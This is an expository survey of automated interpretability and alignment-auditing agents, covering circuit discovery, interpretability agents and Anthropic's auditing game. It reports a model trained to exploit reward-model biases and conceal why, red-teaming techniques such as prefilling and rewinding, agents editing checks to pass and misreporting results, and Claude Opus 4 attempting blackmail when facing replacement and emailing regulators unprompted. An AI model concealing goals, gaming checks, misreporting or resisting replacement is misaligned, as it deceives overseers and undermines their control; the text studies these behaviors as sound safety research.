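In a follow-up competition, teams improved on some of these scores by averaging several methods or by removing edges whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, judge the entries better than or comparable to the strongest existing methods, but some entries did worse than existing methods on particular combinations of task and model. One entry scored 0.57 on IOI with Qwen, where EAP-IG had 0.02, and another scored 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama, where EAP had 0.09.

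### Attribution graphs

An attention head or an MLP often performs many unrelated functions, so a circuit made of them can be hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built circuits from features instead. They trained a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. An algorithm then builds an attribution graph for a single prompt by calculating how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

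A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behavior explained, but this often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then do most of the remaining work by hand. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They also grouped related features manually, because none of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

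For the prompt "36+59=", researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along others. To check this, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

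These checks are needed because the graph describes a substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped the transcoder into a smaller 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. For each graph they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly, but the substitute can still compute them differently. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open-weight models, with an interface where people explore the graphs themselves.

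### Locating a circuit and explaining it

All these methods locate a circuit, but they don't explain it. ACDC's 68 edges show the route that information about the year takes through GPT-2 Small. Three researchers, Hanna, Liu and Variengien, worked out that early components on this route respond to the "17" and that later ones raise the probability of larger numbers. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of such interpretations the major downside of automated methods. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues still described explanation as largely manual, and tested whether agents could explain circuits that had already been located.

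The algorithms took over only execution, one of the four decisions in a research project. They could automate this slow and skilled part of the work without an agent because people had reduced it to one question with a numerical answer, repeated for every edge.

The choices left to people also determine what the algorithm finds. In the IOI task, a researcher can corrupt the prompt by replacing a name with a random one. The search then looks for what makes the model prefer "Mary" to that random name, not how it comes to say "Mary" at all. ACDC would return a circuit in either case, so a person has to know which of the two it explains.

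## 2023 to 2026: agents that run their own interpretability experiments

From 2023, researchers also built agents that choose their own tests, whereas ACDC repeats one test that people designed, and a model that labels neurons usually receives only excerpts picked by a script. A person still tells the agent which neuron, feature or component to explain and what form the answer should take. The agent decides what to try, reads the result and decides when it has enough evidence.

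This gives the AI some choice of method. Researchers can measure the benefit by comparing the explanations of a model that experiments freely with those of a model that reads a fixed set of results in a single pass (a one-shot system).

### Working out an unknown function

The first comparison of this kind used artificial functions instead of neurons. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 functions that imitate parts of a neural network. The agent cannot see a function's code and can only send inputs and read outputs. Some functions do arithmetic, some rearrange letters, and some respond to words about a particular concept. Others return facts, sometimes with a deliberate gap. For example, one gives the capital of every country except those in South America.

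GPT-4 investigated a function that responds to road transport as follows:

| Round | Words GPT-4 tried | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.98, the rest near 0 |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.41, the rest near 0 |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.98, train 0.13, the rest near 0 |
| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54, the rest near 0 |

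It answered that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles. That is nearly right, but the description includes trains, and "train" had scored only 0.13.

GPT-4 chose a good experiment for one numeric function but misread the results. The function stays at 9.7 for low inputs, drops steeply around an input of 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the drop was clear in the outputs (8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7), but GPT-4 reported a drop between −6 and 0.

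GPT-4 wrote code that reproduced 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the letter functions. It scored 82% for describing the letter functions in words, but that test is easier because a judge model only has to use the description to pick the right example out of three. Overall, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Weaker models hardly experimented, and Llama 2 often made up outputs without calling the function.

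For each function, Schwettmann and colleagues also gave GPT-4 ten inputs from human-written lists, two relevant to the function and eight irrelevant. In one version GPT-4 had to answer from these inputs alone, and in another it could then run its own experiments. The scores below come from the three-choice test, where random guessing would score 0.33.

| GPT-4's method | Concept functions | Fact functions |
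|---|---|---|
| Agent, chooses every input itself | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| One-shot, ten given inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agent, starts from the ten given inputs | 0.89 | 0.92 |

On concepts, the agent alone did much worse than the one-shot system. Models tended to begin with everyday words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders or to *The New York Times*. When GPT-4 was given the ten inputs, running its own experiments as well didn't improve its results on concepts but improved them considerably on facts. The comparison somewhat favors the given inputs, because the people who wrote the lists knew the answers. With a real neuron, though, a script can collect the inputs that activate it most strongly without knowing the answer.

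### Experiments on vision neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to real networks that process images. Its agent, MAIA, can retrieve the photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a written prompt, edit existing images and summarize its results. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, Rott Shaham described the goal as an AI researcher that runs interpretability experiments autonomously, in contrast to methods that only label data in one pass.

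Suppose the photographs that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass. A one-shot system cannot determine whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. MAIA can generate images of a dog on a sofa and an empty lawn, test which one activates the neuron, and then edit the dog into a cat to test how specific the response is.

Other researchers continued to use and modify MAIA. The original ran on a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and had to fit each experiment into one fixed function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that writes free-form code and can reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) used a MAIA agent to name the concepts in an image classifier and made the agent conclude after 25 rounds.

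Letting MAIA run its own experiments costs more than labeling neurons in one shot. For *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), researchers ran MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 neurons in each of two vision networks and paid about $65 for one network and $116 for the other. At roughly $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron, this was 14 to 25 times the cost of Transluce's one-shot labels for a language model. On the first run, MAIA produced no description for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in the other. The researchers also tried three open models in place of GPT-4o, but these couldn't write code that ran, and they lost track of the images when the prompt was long.

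### Free choice against fixed data on six circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, made the most direct comparison between an agent's work and that of human researchers. They took six circuits that researchers had already located and explained, including the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small. The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 components. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components and 20 example prompts, and had to work out what each component does.

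The agent's three main tools let it see which words an attention head attends to, read off which next words a component's output favors (the logit lens), and copy activations from one prompt into another (patching). In each round it analyzed the last results, wrote down several hypotheses and proposed experiments to distinguish them, often on prompts it wrote itself. Its instructions required it to use patching at some point, but otherwise it chose which experiments to run and when to stop. Across all runs it made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

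The one-shot system used the same model but didn't let it choose which experiments to run. A script applied the same tools to ten of the prompts, used ten random prompts for the patching, and gave Claude all the output at once.

GPT-5 scored both systems by reading each explanation and deciding which of the published role descriptions for that circuit it matched. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the human researchers. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, and its extra freedom did not consistently help.

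The one-shot system had good evidence because people had already picked the kinds of measurement that usually settle such questions, and a script could run them without any information about the circuit. An agent's own choices should matter more when nobody knows in advance which measurements will be informative, but experiments on these six circuits could not test that.

### Reasons to doubt the tie

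Haklay and colleagues warn against reading too much into these scores, mainly because Claude could already recall some of the answers. When they asked it about the IOI circuit without any data, it listed the attention heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published result. During the experiments Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so nobody would have noticed the problem without asking directly.

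Claude said it didn't know the published result for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, but it still guessed a broadly similar mechanism. A model that can guess the answer gains little from experiments, so testing on familiar circuits could hide a real advantage of the agent.

The published answers are also less reliable than a scoring key should be, so an agent that describes a head correctly could lose points. One head in Pythia-160M, a small model, was labeled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the circuit for objects in boxes, one of the heads that supposedly fetch the right object attended most strongly to that object in only 2% of 500 examples.

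Finally, the score covers only the agent's conclusion. For one head in the IOI circuit, the agent tried sentences with "talked to" and "listened to" instead of "gave", swapped the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head copies the name of whoever isn't acting, but only for people. The published description says the head copies the recipient's name, so a one-shot answer that said only this would have scored just as well. The agent also said that this specialization "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could have shown.

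To find out how much of the IOI result came from memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the evidence. They mixed each tool's real output with a randomly shuffled copy:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the model gets the real data, and at α = 1 it gets only noise. The accuracy of both systems fell sharply once α passed 0.7. Noise would have made little difference if Claude had been reciting the published answer, so memory alone can't explain the results. Below 0.7 the systems lost very little accuracy, which could be because they filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible. The second explanation is plausible. If the real output gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, she still gets about 0.36 at α = 0.6. A random word gets 0.54, but that word changes from prompt to prompt, while the correct name keeps appearing.

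Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between any two heads, and a good explanation should group heads that are close together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is then

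(b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 0.5. The score is negative if the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the average scores for five of the circuits:

| Circuit | Published groups | Agent | One-shot | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
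| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colored objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The agent scored higher on two circuits and the one-shot system on three, but most of these gaps mean little because scores varied so much between runs. A model can't do well on this test by guessing the description the judge expects, although it could still have memorized which heads belong together. The tie therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5's judging or on the exact wording of the published explanations.

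### When the score rewards the wrong explanation

In a study on LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot pipeline for labeling features. They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features of a small Gemma 2 model by hand, and 19 failed. Seven of the failed labels were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would output next. Three were hard to read, such as an 89-word list of weekdays and times for a feature that responds to dates and times in formal announcements. Two were wrong, including one that described a feature as detecting short substrings when it responds to tokens that end in "u".

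Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent with a tool for each kind of failure. It could write sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, and pairs that differ only in the suspected trigger. It could also strengthen the feature while the model was writing to see how the output changed. This worked in some cases where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent found that the feature responds to nouns about television.

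They scored the agent, Delphi and human experts on 27 features, using Delphi's two tests and a third based on how similar the description is to the text:

| Author of the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Text similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The experts had all the same kinds of tools and took care to cover edge cases, yet they did best on only one feature. They described a feature as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This description scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label for the same feature, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5%.

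The experts' description scored 38 points lower than Delphi's label, probably because the scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have trouble applying a description with several conditions. Taken literally, the experts' description covers every sentence that Delphi's label does, plus a few with "thus far" or "to date", which could hardly explain so large a gap. The experts also tried to cover a feature's weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much less orderly than the strongest ones, and this made their descriptions longer and harder to apply.

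The agent adapted to this scorer. On one feature it tested four theories in five rounds, then made 45 attempts to rephrase its answer, for a gain of 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used the tool for changing the model's output, because what it learned that way didn't raise the score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent.

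Parkhamchuk and Payne take the similar scores as weak evidence of a ceiling, and suggest that many features have no clean meaning for any method to find. Features that respond mostly to a single word did get higher scores, whichever method described them. But the script's success shows that neither the agent nor Delphi had reached the ceiling, and the experts' results suggest that a higher score might not mean a better explanation. Each agent run cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

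### Evidence in favor of agents

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that agents improve on one-shot feature labels. Their agent starts with a one-shot label and revises it up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, runs them through the model and checks where the label failed. The original label and its revisions are then ranked together on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

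These percentages overstate how much revision helps, because the original label competes against four revisions. If all five labels were equally good, a revision would still come first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%. Claude's 83% is 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's original label won more than twice as often as its average revision did.

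The individual cases are more convincing. For one feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The agent noticed that the text was in informal French, which the label omitted. The measures were still noisy, though. On one of them, the gap in activation between matching and non-matching prompts, the four revisions scored 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72 standard deviations. All four described informal French about technology in nearly the same words, so most of that spread must come from the particular prompts the agent wrote.

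Picking the best of several labels can still be worthwhile, as Transluce showed with 25 attempts per neuron, but an improvement from doing so doesn't show that later labels were better because the agent had learned from experiments. The extra work cost only about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini, though that was 34 times the cost of a one-shot label.

The system can also search for features when a user knows only the topic, such as Spanish. It runs several groups of prompts through the model and looks for features that are much more active in one group than in the others. Researchers had spent about a day manually finding four neurons that help close quotation marks in a small model trained on Python code. The system found two of them in under two minutes. One of the others responds to both single and double quotes, so comparing the two kinds of quotes could not have revealed it.

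This result is useful, but people had designed the statistical procedure and chosen the groups of prompts, so the language model made the fewest decisions in the part of the system with the clearest gain in speed.

### Circuits with known answers

Memorized results and doubtful scoring keys would matter less if researchers knew for certain what each component does. Khan and colleagues therefore collected 84 small circuits whose function is known from how they were made. For each one, a compiler turned a short program into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Further training then made the transformer's weights look more like an ordinary model's. One circuit calculates the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. One of its components detects each "x" and another computes the average.

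The circuits have 163 components in total, fewer than two each on average. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit because models may have memorized it.

Their agent, HyVE, works through a loop that people designed. It first observes a component's activations, then proposes a hypothesis, and then writes code for an intervention that could refute it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to three in total. At the end it assigns the component to one of five categories, describes its role, and says what the whole circuit does. The results depended heavily on the underlying model:

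| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they seem. The benchmark's counts suggest that two of the five categories apply only to attention components and the other three only to MLPs. If so, always guessing the most common category for each component type would score 64%. Qwen scored barely higher than that, and most of its descriptions were wrong. The description scores are a stricter test. Even the best models averaged below 0.6, but these scores are conservative because Khan and colleagues used the lower of two judges' ratings.

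On 17 components that people checked by hand, nearly all of the stronger models' hypotheses followed from what the models had observed. They failed more often in testing. Claude's code ran, but the experiments it planned often tested only part of its claim. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed, often because it got array dimensions wrong or misused a library function.

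The validation step still helped. Without it, the share of tasks that HyVE described correctly fell from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 83% to 69% with Gemini, but by only 3 points with GPT-5.4 and 1 point with Qwen. This is better evidence that experiments help than the comparison on published circuits, because the correct answers are known for certain and the models couldn't have memorized them from well-known papers. It isn't evidence that giving agents more freedom helps, because people had fixed the order of the steps and required the test.

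Khan and colleagues also gave Claude Code the same model and information for 31 of the circuits, but no prescribed steps. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE (77%), but its descriptions of the components were worse. It ran an intervention that could show cause and effect in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Because an agent can take these shortcuts, a correct description of the task is weak evidence that it has understood the circuit.

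HyVE's results also changed when Khan and colleagues ran it on a naturally trained model, Llama 3 8B. They tested it on a circuit of ten components that the model uses to add three numbers, and had people rate the explanations. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got seven wrong. It often inferred that a component helped produce the answer because the component's output was correlated with it. Some components in this circuit look important, but intervening on them makes almost no difference.

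### When the report doesn't match the code

If an agent runs its own experiments and writes them up, readers need to know whether the report is true. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. In half of the agents' projects, the agents tried to replicate published results. In the other half, they had only a broad goal, such as finding the circuits involved in sarcasm, and had to form their own hypotheses. These projects were closer to open-ended pursuit than any of the labeling or circuit tasks above.

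Bai and colleagues built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to read the reports, rerun the code and test whether the findings held for new data or models. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together. Among the human-written projects, one lacked the code for two sets of experiments described in its paper, and another included a notebook file that wouldn't open.

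In one of the agents' replications, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well the circuit worked, but didn't mention that the code had calculated it from only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full data was 0.72, so the shortcut had made the result look worse, but a reader couldn't have known that.

In a more serious case, again involving the IOI circuit, the agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. By its own calculation, the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's preference for the correct name, so the circuit slightly favored the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion and wrote that instead. In an open-ended project on how models handle unanswerable questions, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

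Human experts who checked the same projects found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Some of the extra ones may be due to strict scoring, since a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. Each project also had only one human reviewer, who was one of the study's authors. Still, the reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks when it could run the code. Agreement dropped to about 45% when it could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human-written ones.

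MechEvalAgent also needed supervision. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted which files it could change and used version control to catch any edits.

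## 2025: agents that audit models for hidden behavior

The interpretability agents mostly explained a neuron, feature or circuit that a person had chosen. An alignment audit is a systematic search of a whole model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviors, and the auditor may not know what kind of flaw to look for. Ordinary safety tests check only whether a model misbehaves, so a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons can pass them.

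In March 2025, Anthropic measured how well people could audit a model with a planted flaw. In July, it gave agents the same task and two related ones.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarizes a March experiment by Marks and colleagues. A red team trained a model with a hidden objective, and four blue teams tried to find it without knowing anything about the training.

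The objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is an AI that learns to imitate people's judgments of a chatbot's answers. Developers train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. The red team invented 52 such biases. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even for an omelette. Others favored needless decimal places and film recommendations.

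The red team started from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. It trained Haiku on AI-written documents that presented the 52 biases as fact.
2. It trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them.
3. It trained Haiku never to admit why it behaved this way. Without this step, Haiku readily said that it wanted high scores.
4. It tested Haiku on the other five biases and on new ones that it introduced only during the test. Haiku exploited those as well.

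The last step is the evidence that Haiku had an objective rather than 47 separate habits. The only link between chocolate and decimal places is that, according to the documents, reward models score both highly.

### How the human teams found the objective

Each team first investigated freely. The organizers then showed each team one of the 52 behaviors and asked it to explain what caused the behavior and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that had a sample of the training data answered correctly, and the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

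Conversations with the model gave auditors many clues but did not explain its behavior. Its sushi recipe included chocolate, with a note that this added depth of flavor. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the start of its answer, a technique called prefilling, the rest sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

The best team succeeded with one researcher in 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, then looked through the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that the sentence activated. One feature, which responded to text about reward-model bias, led the team to the documents from the first training step. With those documents, a team could find the biases in them or prompt the model to list information about them.

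Anthropic found that a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, turned up the same documents as the SAE when given the same sentence. This weakened the initial impression that the SAE had extracted something the model was hiding. The SAE did better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette returned only recipes, but the features active while Haiku wrote the recipe included some for reward-model bias. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused Haiku to include the chocolate.

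The game was easier than a real audit might be, because a small set of documents explained the whole flaw. It could also have been made harder by training the model to resist attempts to make it reveal the flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, after training Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents. When asked to complete a text about the assistant in the third person, the original model mentioned reward-model bias in 11.4% of samples, while the Llama version almost never did.

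### Three auditing agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, July 2025) gives repeatability as a reason for building auditing agents, besides saving researchers' time. Few people are qualified to play an auditing game, and no one can replay it after learning the answer. An agent can restart from the same state as often as researchers like, so they can remove one tool at a time and measure how the agent's results change.

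| | Investigator | Evaluation agent | Red-teaming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people specify | The model has a hidden problem | The behavior to test for | An idea for a conversation, but not the behavior |
| What the agent chooses | What to look into, and how | How to test for the behavior | How to steer the conversation |
| Main tools | Chat, search of the training data, SAE features | Access to the target model, Claude Code | Control over the whole conversation, including fictional tools |
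| What it produces | A cause and a list of behaviors | A working test | Transcripts for people to read |
| Result | Correct in 13% of runs, 42% with pooling | Working test in 88% of runs | 7 of 10 behaviors found |

#### The investigator

The investigator played the same game as the human teams. One of its investigations included these steps:

1. The agent used its interpretability tools on the target model and formed the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often.
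2. It asked the target for travel advice about Switzerland. Tap water is safe there, so an ordinary answer has little reason to mention bottled water.
3. The target recommended packing some.
4. The agent wrote "BINGO!" and took the hypothesis as confirmed.

The question was well chosen, but one answer is weak evidence. A careful researcher would also ask about other destinations and put the same question to an unmodified model. The bottled water answer was also only a symptom, and to win, the agent had to connect such symptoms and trace them to beliefs about reward models.

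Single runs succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes that share the study's title, adds that the outer agent started from ten randomly chosen reports and that one investigation took three to eight hours.

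These figures suggest that the outer agent often overlooked a correct report. If each report has a 13% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

The outer agent succeeded in only 42% of cases. Some of the gap could come from shared errors, since agents with the same model and tools may make the same mistakes. But choosing among ten explanations also seems to have been difficult, and a single correct report would have looked like a minority opinion.

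Access to the training data mattered a great deal, as it had for the human teams. Boyer concludes that an agent needed at least one of semantic search and the interpretability tools to win. The agent did far worse when its interpretability tools drew on data from all three stages of training. That setup is closer to a real audit, where nobody knows in advance which stage caused the problem.

#### The evaluation agent

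The evaluation agent received a written description of a behavior and had to build a test that measures how often a model shows it. In one case, it first looked through the existing files. It then planned to write pairs of questions, one framed as AI safety work and the other neutrally, to test whether the target model treated safety work differently. The remaining items on its to-do list were a script to collect and grade the answers, code to analyze them, documentation, and a trial on the target.

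Anthropic checked the tests using ten models with implanted behaviors. It implanted these through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, rather than through training as in the auditing game. A test counted as working if it distinguished the model with the behavior from one without it. VentureBeat reports five runs per model, so the 88% success rate corresponds to 44 of 50 runs.

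The agent failed mostly on three subtle or rare behaviors: self-promotion, "research sandbagging" (deliberately doing worse at research) and hard-coding (writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem). If all six failures involved these three, the agent succeeded in nine of 15 runs on them and in every run on the other seven behaviors. Sandbagging and hard-coding are among the behaviors that an alignment audit most needs to detect, so the average success rate makes the agent look somewhat better than it is.

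A test that distinguishes two models may still be a poor measure. Boyer lists unrealistic prompts, small samples and too many metrics among the common faults. If a test has 20 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference between two identical models. Giving the agent an example of a prompt that triggered the behavior made its tests worse, perhaps because it built them too closely around that example.

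#### The red-teaming agent

The red-teaming agent starts from a seed instruction, a short idea for how to provoke bad behavior, and talks to the target while posing as a user. It can write the target's system prompt, prefill its answers, invent tools and make up their outputs. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different message. To test for sycophancy, for example, it stated a controversial opinion and asked what the target thought, then rewound and stated the opposite opinion to see whether the answer changed.

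Anthropic tested the agent on the ten models with implanted behaviors. According to Boyer, the agent held two conversations for each of 255 seed instructions, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning. This brought out seven of the ten behaviors. A person, not the agent, had to identify the flaw by reading the suspicious transcripts and noticing what they had in common.

The agent could also take shortcuts that would not exist with a real flaw. Because the behaviors were written into the target's system prompt, the agent sometimes uncovered them through those instructions. In one case, the target had instructions to become peppier as the conversation went on, and the agent picked up the same tone.

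### Comparing the agents

These success rates can't be used to rank the agents, because each agent had a different task. The investigator had to explain a flaw that a model was trained to conceal, while the evaluation agent already knew which behavior it was looking for. The red-teaming agent found 7 out of 10 behaviors, but each behavior had hundreds of chances to appear, so this figure is not a success rate per run.

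Anthropic also ran the investigator on the ten models used to test the other agents, giving it only chat tools and no description of the behavior. Boyer reports that in 50 runs per model, it too failed to identify hard-coding and research sandbagging. All three agents had trouble with these behaviors, whether or not they knew what to look for, so the main difficulty was probably getting the target to show them. A model that hard-codes only when a programming problem is too difficult will look normal on easy problems, and the red-teaming agent's coding problems weren't very hard.

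The evaluation agent had the most narrowly defined task. People set its question, but it chose the method and did the analysis. The red-teaming agent had a more open-ended question but left most of the judging to others. The investigator agent made the most decisions, since it picked its own hypotheses, tested them and decided when it had an answer. But people had told it that there was a hidden flaw and what a complete answer should contain, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know either of these things.

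Anthropic both developed and tested the investigator on the auditing game, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model, despite the company's precautions against overfitting. The implanted flaws may also differ from those that arise by accident. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since provided 56 models with a wider range of hidden behaviors, but people implanted those too.

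Some of the agents' mistakes were unlike those of human auditors. The agents lost track of what they had done during long investigations and often read only the first page of a tool's results. This weakens the case for using agents in place of people to compare tools. For example, a tool that returns one short list may suit an agent with a poor memory, even if an experienced researcher would get more from a tool that allows browsing.

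### The audit of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic built the red-teaming agent for its spring 2025 audit of Claude Opus 4, in which nobody knew beforehand what the audit should find. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which reports on the models' testing, researchers wrote 207 seed instructions. Some gave Opus 4 an apparent opportunity to disable its own safeguards, while others had the agent and Opus 4 talk freely. The agent held 414 conversations with the final version of Opus 4, most of them 32 messages long.

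Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions that people had chosen, such as deception, self-preservation and bizarre behavior. Researchers also spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several versions of Opus 4. Anthropic calls these conversations its biggest single source of information about the model's alignment.

In about 13% of the audit conversations, Opus 4 drifted into spiritual or mystical language within 50 turns, even when it had a specific and sometimes harmful task. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" state. In one conversation, where the auditing agent was trying to provoke dangerous reward-seeking, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network and ended by writing about a "gateless gate".

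The agent found this tendency toward spirituality without needing a seed instruction that mentioned it, which is an advantage of letting an agent explore. People had also seen the tendency in other Claude models, and it was much stronger when Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4 and let them talk. Researchers decided how to interpret the finding. They discussed it mainly in the chapter on the model's possible welfare and did not treat it as a sign of hidden goals.

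Human judgment mattered even more for findings about initiative, because counting drastic actions doesn't show whether taking them is a flaw. A classifier searched the 414 conversations for drastic actions that nobody had directly asked for and found 58, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. In a related example, Opus 4 was working for a fictional drug company when it discovered fraud in a clinical trial and emailed regulators and a news outlet. Anthropic considered such whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle" but too likely to go wrong when the model has incomplete information, and advised users against prompts that encourage bold action.

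The scores are also useful only for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the seed instructions. For example, a model can't report wrongdoing if the seed instructions lead to a conversation that contains none.

The agents missed some important behavior. When Anthropic ran the investigator on its production models, Boyer notes, the agent found that they would write harmful content but missed blackmail and excessive initiative. To find blackmail, an auditor has to put the model in a situation where it has a motive, a secret and no better option. Anthropic's researchers had designed a scenario with all three, in which Opus 4 learned from emails that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails described the replacement as more capable but similar in its values.

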